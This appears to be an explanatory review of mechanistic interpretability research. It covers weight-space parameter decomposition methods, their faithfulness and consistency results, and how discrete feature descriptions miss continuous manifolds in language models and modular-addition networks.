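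A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The study classified claims partly by verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, so the figure doesn't mean that half of the findings are wrong.

In steering, researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A vector that reliably makes a model refuse can be used to control refusal, but it may mix several concepts or work by a route that the model doesn't normally use. To show that the vector corresponds to a variable in the model, researchers would need evidence that it works on new kinds of prompts, leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged, and combines predictably with changes to other variables.

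## Can the weights be split into separate mechanisms?

Sparse autoencoders, interchange interventions and most circuit searches work on activations, which a network computes using its weights. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that reading activations doesn't immediately explain the computations that produced them. For example, a latent can show that a layer represents quotation marks without showing which weights detect them or which later weights use that information. Some researchers therefore look for units in the weights themselves.

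### Mechanisms as vectors of weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced this approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025). They treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and look for a set of vectors that add up to it. Each vector in the set, called a parameter component, is a candidate mechanism. The researchers find it natural to look for mechanisms among the weights because training builds a network by adjusting them.

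Their example is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. A single parameter component can still hold the fact, with nonzero entries for the weights involved and zeros everywhere else. Removing the component should change the output when the network uses the fact, and not otherwise. A component can therefore span multiple neurons, heads and layers. There can also be more components than neurons, which allows for superposition.

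Later versions of the method first split each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents. A subcomponent reads the activation along one direction, *v*, and writes the result along another, *u*. For example, if *v* = (1, 0, 2), *u* = (3, 1) and the incoming activation is (2, 5, 1), the subcomponent reads 1·2 + 0·5 + 2·1 = 4 and writes 4 times (3, 1), or (12, 4). The full matrix's output is the sum of its subcomponents' outputs.

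A transcoder may compute things that the original network can't, because it is wider and has a different form. By contrast, every combination of parameter components is a possible setting of the original network's weights, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out.

### Four demands on a decomposition

There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix into a sum, so the method needs rules for choosing one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* sets four:

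- Parameter faithfulness: the components add up to the network's weights.
- Minimality: on any one input, the network needs as few components as possible to produce its output.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: any set of components that includes the necessary ones is enough to reproduce the output.
- Simplicity: each component contains as little computational machinery as possible.

Without the simplicity requirement, one could treat the whole network as a single component. Minimality assumes that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. If it did, the researchers say, nobody could divide it into separable functional units.

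These demands concern only sums, outputs and the complexity of each component. If someone rotates the residual stream and adjusts the weights to compensate, the components rotate too and still meet the demands. The same holds if someone rescales a ReLU neuron, even though this changes the clusters found by grouping raw weights. So in principle, two networks that compute the same function in the same way should get the same components.

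### Removable in any combination

Mechanistic faithfulness is the least obvious of the four demands, but a network with one weight is enough to explain it. The network multiplies its input by 3. Suppose someone writes the weight as 3 + 5 − 5 and claims that only the first component is necessary. On an input of 1, the output depends on which components remain:

| Components left in place | Output |
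|---|---|
| 3, 5 and −5 | 3 |
| 3 only | 3 |
| 3 and 5 | 8 |
| 3 and −5 | −2 |

Dropping 5 and −5 together changes nothing, so this split would pass a test that removes all the supposedly unnecessary components at once. But dropping only −5 gives 8 instead of 3. Partial removals must also leave the result unchanged, and halving the 5 while dropping the −5 gives 5.5. The split can meet the requirement only if all three components are listed as necessary, which makes it less minimal than the unsplit 3.

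The requirement also excludes a more serious kind of false decomposition, a lookup table. For a dataset of 100 inputs, a lookup table has one component per input, with weights chosen so that this component alone gives the network's output on that input. Each of these components is marked as necessary only on its own input. A final component, marked as never necessary, makes the components add up to the right total.

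For the one-weight network, this gives a hundred components of 3 and a final component of −297. They add up to 3, and each input needs only one component, which gives the right output by itself. In a large network, the same recipe would produce a list of memorised answers, which someone could write without examining how the network computes them. Requiring that the unneeded components can be removed in any combination rules this out, because leaving a second component of 3 in place changes the output from 3 to 6.

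For the same reason, the method should resist the feature splitting seen in sparse autoencoders. Narrow copies of one mechanism would add to the output whenever they stayed in place.

The demand also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one prompt and a second set explains it on another, the two sets together should still explain the output on both prompts. Otherwise, explanations of single prompts could never be combined into an explanation of the network.

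But it doesn't settle how to treat redundancy. In the earlier network, h1 and h2 both copy the input, and the output is on if either is on. Marking only h1 as necessary meets the demand, because the output is right whenever h1 is in place. Marking only h2 as necessary meets it for the same reason. The network therefore has two minimal answers, and each leaves out a working backup.

### From attributions to adversarial ablation

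Nobody can test every combination of thousands of components, so researchers have to approximate. Their three methods differ mainly in how they do this.

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate how much each component of the weights affects the output on a given input. It keeps the *k* components with the largest estimates, runs the network with only their sum as its weights, and trains the components so that the output matches the original network's. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks. One computed more functions than it had neurons, and another spread its functions over several layers.

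This approach had three weaknesses, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, set out to fix in June 2025. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, gradients can misjudge importance, and the researcher has to choose *k* without knowing how many mechanisms an input uses. The stochastic method works with rank-one subcomponents instead. A small additional network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance, *g*, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). At every training step, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

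*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with *g* = 1 always stays in place, while one with *g* = 0 can take any strength from nothing to full. Training keeps the masked network's output close to the original, and a penalty pushes *g* down wherever possible. Over many steps, the random masks sample many combinations. The method succeeded on the earlier toy networks and on two harder ones that had defeated its predecessor.

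However, random masks rarely come close to the worst case. Suppose a bad decomposition contains 100 pairs like 5 and −5, all marked as unnecessary. Random masks typically shift the output by about 20, because the errors from different pairs mostly cancel, but a mask that keeps every 5 and drops every −5 shifts it by 500. When the researchers trained a language model's decomposition on random masks alone, they could find masks under which the model did worse than random guessing.

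The third method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore uses an optimiser to search for harmful masks, repeatedly adjusting the values of *r* to increase the difference between the masked and original outputs. Training then changes the subcomponents and their importances so that these masks affect the output less. According to the forum post that accompanied *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, this step seemed important for identifying which subcomponents matter on a given prompt.

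### What the training rewards

VPD minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

*L* = β₁*L*(adversarial) + β₂*L*(random) + β₃*L*(importance) + β₄*L*(frequency) + β₅*L*(remainder)

The adversarial and random terms promote mechanistic faithfulness by measuring the KL divergence between the original output and the output under harmful or random masks. The random term also keeps training from stalling early on.

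The importance term encourages minimality by penalising the sum of *g*ᵖ over all subcomponents, where the exponent *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. The remainder term encourages parameter faithfulness by penalising any difference between a weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. Any remaining difference is treated as an extra component, so that all the components together sum exactly to the weight matrix. This extra component has an importance of zero, so the optimiser can remove it.

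The frequency term serves simplicity. Limiting subcomponents to rank one isn't enough, because two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes add up to a matrix of rank one. In some earlier runs, the researchers saw subcomponents that seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the value they read was positive or negative. The frequency term multiplies a subcomponent's total importance in a batch by the logarithm of one plus that total:

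*s* log₂(1 + *s*)

Suppose a subcomponent does two jobs and is necessary at 200 positions in a batch, 100 for each job. Its frequency term is 200 × log₂ 201, or about 1,530. With two separate subcomponents, each term would be 100 × log₂ 101, for a total of about 1,332. The importance term is the same either way, so the frequency term favors splitting.

### Decomposing a small language model

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. They started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were alive at the end, meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. An average position in a text needed 205 subcomponents, about 2% of those alive.

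They tested how well the subcomponents reproduced the model by measuring each version's prediction error on new text. They also compared this error with the original model's error at earlier stages of training, to see how much training the original needed to reach the same level.

| Version | Prediction loss | Share of original training needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
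| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with *g* above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with *g* above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

At a loss of 2.94, the reduced model gives the correct next token, on average, about 79% of the probability that the original model gave it. That is a modest drop for a model that keeps about 2% of its live subcomponents at each position. But the original model had reached the same loss after 12% of its training, so the discarded 98% includes much of what it learned later. The researchers note that the equivalent figure was 10% when a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents replaced a single layer of GPT-4, though the two models are hard to compare.

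To check for feature splitting, the decomposition was repeated with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. The number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all their latents, however many they had. This is good evidence that VPD stops dividing the network at some point, which sparse autoencoders don't seem to do.

A second check is less convincing. In a transcoder with about 4,000 latents per layer, 57% of the latents had more than one close match in a transcoder with 32,000, as expected if they had split. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest. But VPD's subcomponents are not very similar from run to run, and a subcomponent with no match would also count as unsplit.

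VPD's subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder latents, but only after the researchers ignored causal importances below 0.1. They justify this cutoff by pointing out that it hardly affects the model's predictions. They measured interpretability with an intruder test, in which a language model is given several texts that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out.

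### One behaviour across several heads

Researchers often name attention heads after what they do. A "previous-token head", for example, attends mostly to the token just before the current one. In this model, one of the six second-layer heads fits that description, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Several other heads in the layer also give that token substantial attention.

VPD traced this behaviour to two subcomponents whose weights are each spread over several heads. An attention head computes how much to attend to each earlier position by comparing a query from the current position with a key from the earlier one. One of the subcomponents is in the query matrix and is necessary on 96.7% of tokens. The other is in the key matrix and is necessary on 99.8%. They interact most strongly when the two positions are close together. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly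 reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had been attending to them. Ablating any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

The heads seem to attend to the same position but read largely different information from it, since the parts of the residual stream they read from overlap little more than chance would predict, and in some cases less. Because the heads share the rule for where to attend, counting query subcomponents gives one previous-token unit, while counting heads would give several.

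Even this query subcomponent takes part in a second behaviour. It pairs with a key subcomponent that is necessary on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to the last boundary in the text, at different distances in different heads. The pair may therefore be a better unit than either subcomponent alone.

A third case shows that a subcomponent can respond strongly even when the model doesn't need it. Another query subcomponent responds to most forms of verbs such as "be" and "seem", but it is usually necessary only after words such as "it" or "there", as in "there is". It appears to help locate those words, and when they are missing it has nothing to interact with. A method based only on activations would count every "is" as a use of this subcomponent.

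Minimality distinguishes mechanisms by the inputs on which the model needs them, so it can't tell apart two mechanisms that the model needs on every input. In the forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one contributor noted that the method would struggle to separate a layer's circuits if the layer had many that were all active at every position of every prompt.

### Separate runs find different subcomponents

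The team repeated the decomposition with different random seeds. They matched each subcomponent with the most similar one in another run and averaged the cosine similarities.

| What they compared | Average best match |
|---|---|
| VPD, directions written (*u*) | 0.48 |
| VPD, directions read (*v*) | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 |
| Transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
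| Transcoders trained layer by layer | 0.81 |

Before training, the figures for VPD were 0.13 for each direction and 0.01 for whole subcomponents, so the agreement after training is far above chance. But it is low for a method meant to find a network's own mechanisms. Agreement is much higher for ordinary transcoders, which are trained layer by layer.

The researchers are unsure how much this matters, since they consider mechanistic faithfulness more important than consistency. They suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions. This would explain the result, but it would weaken the claim that any particular subcomponent belongs to the network.

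Some of the disagreement could be harmless. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, point out that some mechanisms have a rank higher than one. For instance, a mechanism that copies a two-dimensional plane is the sum of two subcomponents, and any two perpendicular directions in the plane can define them. Different runs could then find different subcomponents with the same sum. If this were the main cause, grouping subcomponents into larger components should have raised the agreement a lot, but it only rose from 0.28 to 0.32. But the grouping procedure was rough, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation.

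### How removable are the unnecessary parts?

The researchers measured mechanistic faithfulness by letting the optimiser search for harmful masks for longer. These masks could weaken or remove only the parts that the decomposition had marked as unnecessary.

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the search had found a way to make the model worse than that by removing supposedly unnecessary parts. The decomposition therefore does not meet the third demand as stated.

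The researchers argue that a decomposition shouldn't have to meet this criterion completely. Suppose a network in superposition contains 100 circuits that are idle on a certain input, and each one shifts the output by 0.01, up or down at random. Together they typically shift it by about 0.1, which the network can tolerate. If an optimiser removes only the circuits that shift the output down, the remaining ones shift it up by about 0.5. To withstand this, the decomposition would have to mark all 100 idle circuits as necessary, although the network isn't using them in any ordinary sense.

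They therefore test with an optimiser that must use the same masks for every text in a batch, so it can exploit a systematic flaw but not noise that happens to line up on one input. They suggest judging robustness by the ablations people would realistically perform and the inputs those people care about.

This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it doesn't justify the results in the table. They already come from the restricted search, with masks shared across 128 texts, so noise on a single input is unlikely to explain them. The researchers think much greater robustness is possible, but they don't know how much is needed for explanations of single prompts to combine into an explanation of the whole model. A developer who deletes several subcomponents that look unnecessary could do damage that deleting any one of them would not reveal.

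### The comparison with transcoders

In an initial comparison that replaced all four MLP blocks at once, VPD predicted text better than transcoders with the same number of active units, under three ways of counting them. This may not show that VPD is better overall, because it trains on the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained to reproduce each layer separately.

When the transcoders and VPD had the same training objective, VPD lost its lead. The best transcoders with 16 active latents raised the prediction loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. But these transcoders did well only under the conditions they had trained in. Some had trained on the original activations and others on activations that already contained errors from earlier replacements. When the researchers tested each group under the other's conditions, the transcoders raised the loss by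 between 1.6 and 3.5, while VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42.

This suggests that the transcoders learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of reproducing what each block does. So VPD's results hold up better under different conditions, but its description of the model is no more compact.

### Rank, frequency and grouping are choices

The method handles the requirement of simplicity least directly. The researchers want a short description of the computation, including its nonlinear steps, but they minimise the rank of each piece and how often the model needs it. They call these measures proxies and say they have no reason to think they are the best ones. A different proxy could divide the same weights differently.

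A mechanism that spans several matrices also has to be assembled from subcomponents, and this requires another setting. The grouping procedure merges subcomponents that the model tends to need at the same time, and a number α sets the penalty for large groups. For two subcomponents that are necessary equally often, the procedure favours merging if

α < [*c*/(1 − *c*)] × ½ log₂ *k*

where *c* is the share of one subcomponent's uses that coincide with the other's, and *k* is the number of groups. With 10,000 groups, two subcomponents that coincide half the time merge if α is below 6.6, and two that coincide 80% of the time merge if it is below 26.6. At α = 5 both pairs become single units, but at α = 10 only the second pair does.

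The researchers didn't tune α carefully and mostly interpreted subcomponents without grouping them. The grouping procedure considers only subcomponents that are necessary at the same position in the text, so it could miss the connection between the query and key parts of an induction head, which may never be necessary at the same position.

### Decomposing only what a few prompts use

Before VPD existed, two independent researchers, Christensen and Smith (2025), tried the stochastic method on transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They trained a toy two-layer transformer to find an earlier occurrence of a special token and copy the token that followed it. The decomposition recovered the expected two steps, using one subcomponent in each query and key matrix, one in the first value matrix and 11 in the second, which has to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens. The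 outputs matched the original model's almost perfectly, but the attention pattern in the first layer differed noticeably (a KL divergence of 0.385), so matching outputs don't guarantee that every intermediate step matches.

They also decomposed GPT-2 on just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf, and found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing one or two directions in the first MLP block made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one sentence, with little effect on the other. They warn that when a decomposition covers little of a model, training can write new computations into the components that the sentences don't use, so a small circuit found this way might be an artifact of the method.

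Vigouroux and Sharkey (Sharkey also worked on VPD) tried to prevent this by training on two streams of text. On the target prompts, a few subcomponents must reproduce the output. On ordinary text, a catch-all component holds the rest of the weights, and the subcomponents must interfere as little as possible. When they decomposed a 12-layer model on the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" without the ordinary text, every subcomponent had large side effects elsewhere. With both streams, they could delete the completion "np" or "pd" and leave other predictions almost unchanged.

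In a harder test, the researchers took two pairs of subcomponents that seemed specific to the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", and swapped the directions those subcomponents write to. The edited model completed the first prompt with "pd" and the second with "np", and most other predictions barely changed. This is the best evidence so far that such subcomponents can correspond to working parts, because training had not optimised for the swap and the researchers tried it on only these two pairs. They acknowledge that it is an easy case, since both completions are short memorised sequences.

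The targeted method gives more consistent results across seeds than the full decomposition did, at least for these prompts. But the units it finds depend on the prompts, which partly determine how finely it divides the model. In the four-layer model that VPD decomposed, the targeted method needed 77 subcomponents for the two import prompts, while the same prompts activated 1,708 in the full decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that the targeted method merges mechanisms that always work together on the chosen text, even if other text would separate them.

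They also tested redundancy by training a toy network in which either of two attention layers could copy a number on its own. The decomposition missed many of the duplicate parts, which ended up in the catch-all component. They found preliminary signs of the same problem when they decomposed the four-layer model on CSS, a language for styling web pages. This is a serious gap for someone who wants to erase a capability, because minimality rewards the method for leaving out backups.

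### Rival methods for larger models

Christensen and Smith describe local loss landscape decomposition, which looks for directions in weight space that can reconstruct the gradients for individual inputs rather than the weights themselves. These units can have a rank higher than one.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions, and that the weights alone don't show which pieces the model uses. They therefore use activations too, training a sparse autoencoder and a weight decomposition together, with one latent for each piece of the matrix. A piece is on only when its latent is active, and the active pieces must reproduce the matrix's output directly. They also tested a transcoder, which they interpret as a special case of the same idea.

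They compared these methods with VPD on one matrix from each of three models. The first score in each cell below comes from an intruder test with five texts, where guessing gives 0.20. The second measures how well removing selected pieces changed one chosen feature and spared others, relative to removing random pieces, so 1 means no better than random.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
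|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' method | 0.68; 3.1 | 0.62; 2.7 | 0.57; 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 0.54; 3.0 | 0.29; 4.3 | 0.60; 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.37; 0.9 | 0.20; 0.5 | 0.22; 0.9 |

VPD's pieces were close to uninterpretable in the two larger models, and editing them was no more precise than editing random pieces. Cao and colleagues attribute this partly to VPD's reliance on the final output, which provides little information about a matrix deep inside a large model. When they added their own term for the matrix's output to VPD, its intruder scores improved, but only to 0.25 and 0.24 in the larger models.

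This result raises doubts about whether VPD can scale, but the comparison was not neutral. Cao and colleagues designed the method that performed better, and VPD needs careful tuning for each new model. The editing test also measures effects on the latents of a separate sparse autoencoder, which should favour a method built around such latents.

Their method also drops two requirements that made parameter decomposition attractive, that the pieces add up to the original weights and that they can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues found that the terms enforcing these requirements had mixed or harmful effects on their scores. Without them, the training objective doesn't exclude a pair like 5 and −5. The precise edits don't rule out such a pair either, because subtracting any rank-one matrix from the weights changes the output along the direction that matrix writes to, whether or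 not the network used it as a separate part.

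## When does a description in discrete units mislead?

Neurons, latents, circuits and subcomponents all describe a network as a list of separate parts. But activations and weights are continuous numbers, and nothing in ordinary training pushes a network to compute in separate pieces. A list of units can mislead in three ways:

- The network represents a quantity that varies smoothly, and the list cuts it into pieces.
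- The list has the right inputs and outputs for a step, but the step itself isn't a combination of separate features.
- Many parts contribute a little each, and the list leaves them out.

### Counting the characters in a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, such as old emails and source code. The model's input tokens aren't labelled with their lengths. In one prompt, lines can hold 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", would take the line to 51, so the model predicts a line break. If the next word is "tin" instead, it fits, and the model predicts it.

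The computation has four steps:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. This gives the character count.
2. Other heads measure the width of earlier lines in a similar way, and the model stores the result at the line breaks.
3. Later heads compare the count with the width to estimate how many characters remain.
4. Near the end, the model combines this estimate with the length of the word it would otherwise predict.

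To find out how the model stores the count, the researchers averaged its activations over all positions with the same count, for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a smooth curve that twists through six dimensions, which contain 95% of the variance among the averages. Researchers call a smooth curve or surface of this kind a manifold. Replacing a prompt's point on the curve with the point for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break. Removing the six dimensions seriously worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

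A straight line would be simpler than a curve, but fitting 150 distinguishable counts on it would require some very long vectors. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. On the curve, all the vectors have similar lengths, neighbouring counts have similar directions, and six dimensions are enough.

The curve also helps the model compare counts with widths. An attention head compares two positions by taking the dot product of their vectors, which depends on the angle between them. Suppose, to simplify, that counts and widths both lie on a circle, with two degrees per character. A count of 45 is at 90° and a width of 50 is at 100°. If a head rotates every count by 10°, each count lines up with the width five greater. If counts and widths were plain numbers, the dot product would simply multiply them, and the result doesn't depend only on the difference between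 them. A count of 45 and a width of 50 give 2,250, while a count of 30 and a width of 80 give 2,400, although the first line has 5 characters left and the second has 50.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real curves. In the residual stream, the vectors for counts and widths are only loosely aligned, with cosines of at most about 0.25. One head's weights transform them so that each count's vector aligns almost perfectly with the vector for a slightly larger width. This head gives similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters remain, but other heads use different offsets, and the sum of all their outputs distinguishes the whole range.

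The account also led to a successful prediction. Some of the counting heads respond to the characters "@@", which mark the start of a block in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt drew these heads' attention away from the last line break and disrupted the model's prediction. When the researchers inserted 180 different pairs of characters, most had only a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code.

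### The same count in ten pieces

The researchers had begun with a dictionary of 10 million latents, ten of which track the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. Two or three are active at a time. Together the ten reproduce the curve well, with slight kinks near each latent's vector.

The discrete account is therefore true, as Gurnee and colleagues emphasise, but it is needlessly complex. It presents one variable as ten units, and a single rotation as a table of connections with an entry for every pair of a count latent and a width latent. If there were ten of each, the table would have 100 entries. Gurnee and colleagues call this added complexity a "complexity tax".

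Language models contain other curves besides the line-breaking one. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found that models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. A circle suits quantities that repeat, because moving forward two days is the same rotation whether it goes from Saturday to Monday or from Tuesday to Thursday.

A circle also shows why the pieces depend on the SAE. Latents usually can't have negative activations, so an SAE needs dictionary vectors on all sides of the circle. Four vectors at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° can reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active at once. For example, the point at 30° is 0.87 times the first vector plus 0.5 times the second. Vectors at 10°, 100°, 190° and 280° work equally well, so two training runs can learn different sets. If only one latent can be active at a time, four vectors miss up to half of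 a point's squared length, and reducing that maximum to 7% takes 12 vectors.

Steering with one of these latents can also go wrong. If the activation starts at 90°, raising the latent for 0° from 0 to 1 moves it to 45° but also takes it off the circle, to 1.41 times the radius, where no day of the week lies. Staying on the circle requires lowering the other latent at the same time.

### Do sparse autoencoders capture manifolds?

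Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of latents describes the whole manifold. In shattering, different latents cover separate patches. In dilution, many overlapping latents are active and no small group is enough. They use three measures to tell these apart:

- Restricted R² is the share of a manifold's variance that the SAE still reconstructs when only *n* selected latents are kept. A score near 1 counts as capture if *n* is the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which is two for a circle.
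- Support size is the number of latents active on at least 10% of the manifold's points.
- Receptive-field spread is the typical distance between the points that activate one latent, divided by the typical distance between any two points on the manifold. It is near 0 for a latent that covers a small patch and near 1 for one that is active everywhere.

The first test of the SAEs used synthetic data, made by mixing 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions, with four shapes in each activation. The SAEs had 512 latents and could use between 3 and 25 at once. They captured the shapes best with about four active latents. With fewer, the shapes shattered, and with many more, they became diluted.

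They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. To trace the manifolds, they used sets of texts that varied mainly in one respect, such as the temperature in a sentence about the weather. Restricted R² kept rising as they added latents and levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions each manifold occupied, so the SAEs were in the diluted regime. In the texts that varied the year, most of the SAEs had some latents that responded to the year's last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that tracked the decade.

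Part of this shortfall comes from the measure. A perfect four-latent description of a circle would have a restricted R² of only 0.5 when limited to two of its latents, because those two cover only part of the circle. But that can't explain a plateau well beyond the expected size.

Different SAEs had only weakly similar dictionary vectors, but on a given manifold their latents together produced very similar coordinates. The manifold therefore seems to be a property of the network, while how it is divided into latents depends on the SAE. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds. The ten count latents in Claude may be an exception, since Gurnee and colleagues found them in dictionaries of several sizes, but those dictionaries were all of one kind.

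### Curves that the network mostly ignores

Finding a curve in the activations doesn't show that the network computes with it. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) examines how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers. The model's representations of the numbers lie on a curve, but it compares them mainly by using a single direction for each.

An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where it is added to the residual stream in a direction nearly perpendicular to the second number's. The two numbers then define a point in a plane. Some neurons compare the numbers within limited ranges, such as when both are small, and neurons in the next layer combine these results into an overall comparison. Moving the activation within the plane, which covers two of the stream's 3,584 dimensions, was enough to change the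 answer predictably.

This is consistent with the line-breaking study. In Claude, attention heads have to match counts with widths, and a dot product can't do that with plain numbers. In Qwen, MLP neurons compare the two numbers after both have reached the same position, and two straight directions are enough for that. The last step of line-breaking is similar, because the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

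One manifold can also serve two operations that use different parts of it. In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) trained a small attention model to output the largest number so far in a sequence. The model represented the numbers 1 to 1,000 on a curve stretched along one main direction. For one number in a sequence, they replaced either its position along that direction or the rest of its representation with the values for a larger number. They measured how often the model treated the number as larger when choosing the maximum (order) and how often it output the larger number's name (identity).

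| Part replaced | Order changed | Identity changed |
|---|---|---|
| Main direction | 40% | under 1% |
| Everything else | under 3% | 92% |
| Whole vector | nearly always | nearly always |

The main direction thus helps select among the numbers, and the rest identifies the selected number. The separation is imperfect, especially for numbers close together, and the model is tiny. Still, the result shows that treating a whole manifold as one unit can be too coarse, although dividing it into latents can be too fine.

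A network may represent a continuous quantity if a family of latents is active over successive, overlapping ranges of values and intermediate activations produce intermediate outputs. Bhalla and colleagues saw outputs change gradually when they moved Llama's activations from one temperature or colour towards the next. To test whether an operation needs the curve that the activations form, a researcher can change only their position along one straight direction and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

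### A network that adds by approximating an integral

The clearest example of an operation that a list of features doesn't explain comes from small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime. With the prime 59, 40 + 30 gives 11, as on a clock with 59 hours.

The features on either side of the hidden layer have been known since 2023. The network places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *ka*, for a handful of frequencies *k*. At the output, each possible answer *c* gets a score based on cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct. The features are therefore sines and cosines of the two inputs before the hidden layer, and of their sum after it. It took longer to explain how the ReLU neurons compute the second set of features from the first.

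- Nanda and colleagues (2023) concluded that the layer multiplies sines and cosines, as the formula for the cosine of a sum requires. They tried every input to confirm that the results fitted, but didn't explain how the neurons multiply. This became known as the clock algorithm.
- A later conjecture was that the neurons approximate squares, since *xy* = (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4.
- Zhong and colleagues (2023) studied networks whose attention weights the two numbers equally. These networks average the two points on the circle, and the layer then doubles the angle of the average. This is the pizza algorithm, and they too confirmed it by trying every input.
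- Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how the layer doubles the angle. Its neurons approximate an integral.

The average of the two points lies at the angle *k*(*a* + *b*)/2, half of what the answer needs. Each neuron has its own phase φ, which determines the angle that activates it most, and its outgoing weight for the answer *c* is proportional to cos(*kc* + 2φ). If there were infinitely many neurons, with phases covering the whole circle evenly, their sum would be

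∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

A real network has finitely many neurons, and each contributes one rectangle under the curve, as in a Riemann sum.

Eight neurons are enough to show how this works. Suppose their phases are 45° apart and the inputs make *k*(*a* + *b*) equal to 40°, so the average lies at 20°. Four neurons are active, with values of 0.94, 0.91, 0.34 and 0.42. Whatever the inputs, these four most favour answers at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° respectively. Adding four arrows with those lengths and directions gives an arrow at 39°, about 1° from the correct answer, although none of the eight neurons has its peak at 40°.

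The trained networks fit this account closely. In the main network, which has 512 neurons, the outgoing phase was almost exactly twice the incoming phase (R² above 0.99), and the phases were spread roughly evenly around the circle. The account also held in 150 other networks. Yip and colleagues used it to bound the layer's error from the weights alone, without running all 3,481 pairs of inputs. The guarantee is modest, because they count any bound below 100% error as a success, but the earlier accounts offered no guarantee without running every pair.

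The integral also explains why the networks use a weaker signal at twice the main frequency, a detail that a simple list would probably omit. When the two points are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is at the centre and has no angle, so the method fails. The networks compensate with the weaker signal, because the same two points coincide at twice the frequency. A description that gave each neuron only its main frequency would leave out this signal, even though it would capture more than 96% of the variance in most neurons' inputs.

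Researchers have since questioned whether clock and pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximations of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) studied all the neurons with the same frequency as one object. In both kinds of network, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc, with more than 99% of the variance in two dimensions. Clock and pizza may therefore be the same mechanism when described for a group of neurons, even though they looked like two at a finer grain.

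One sign that a description in discrete units misleads is that a researcher knows the features before and after a step but can describe the step itself only with a table of every input and its result. Another sign is that adding neurons of the same kind makes the result more exact without giving the network any new function.

### Words and their roles

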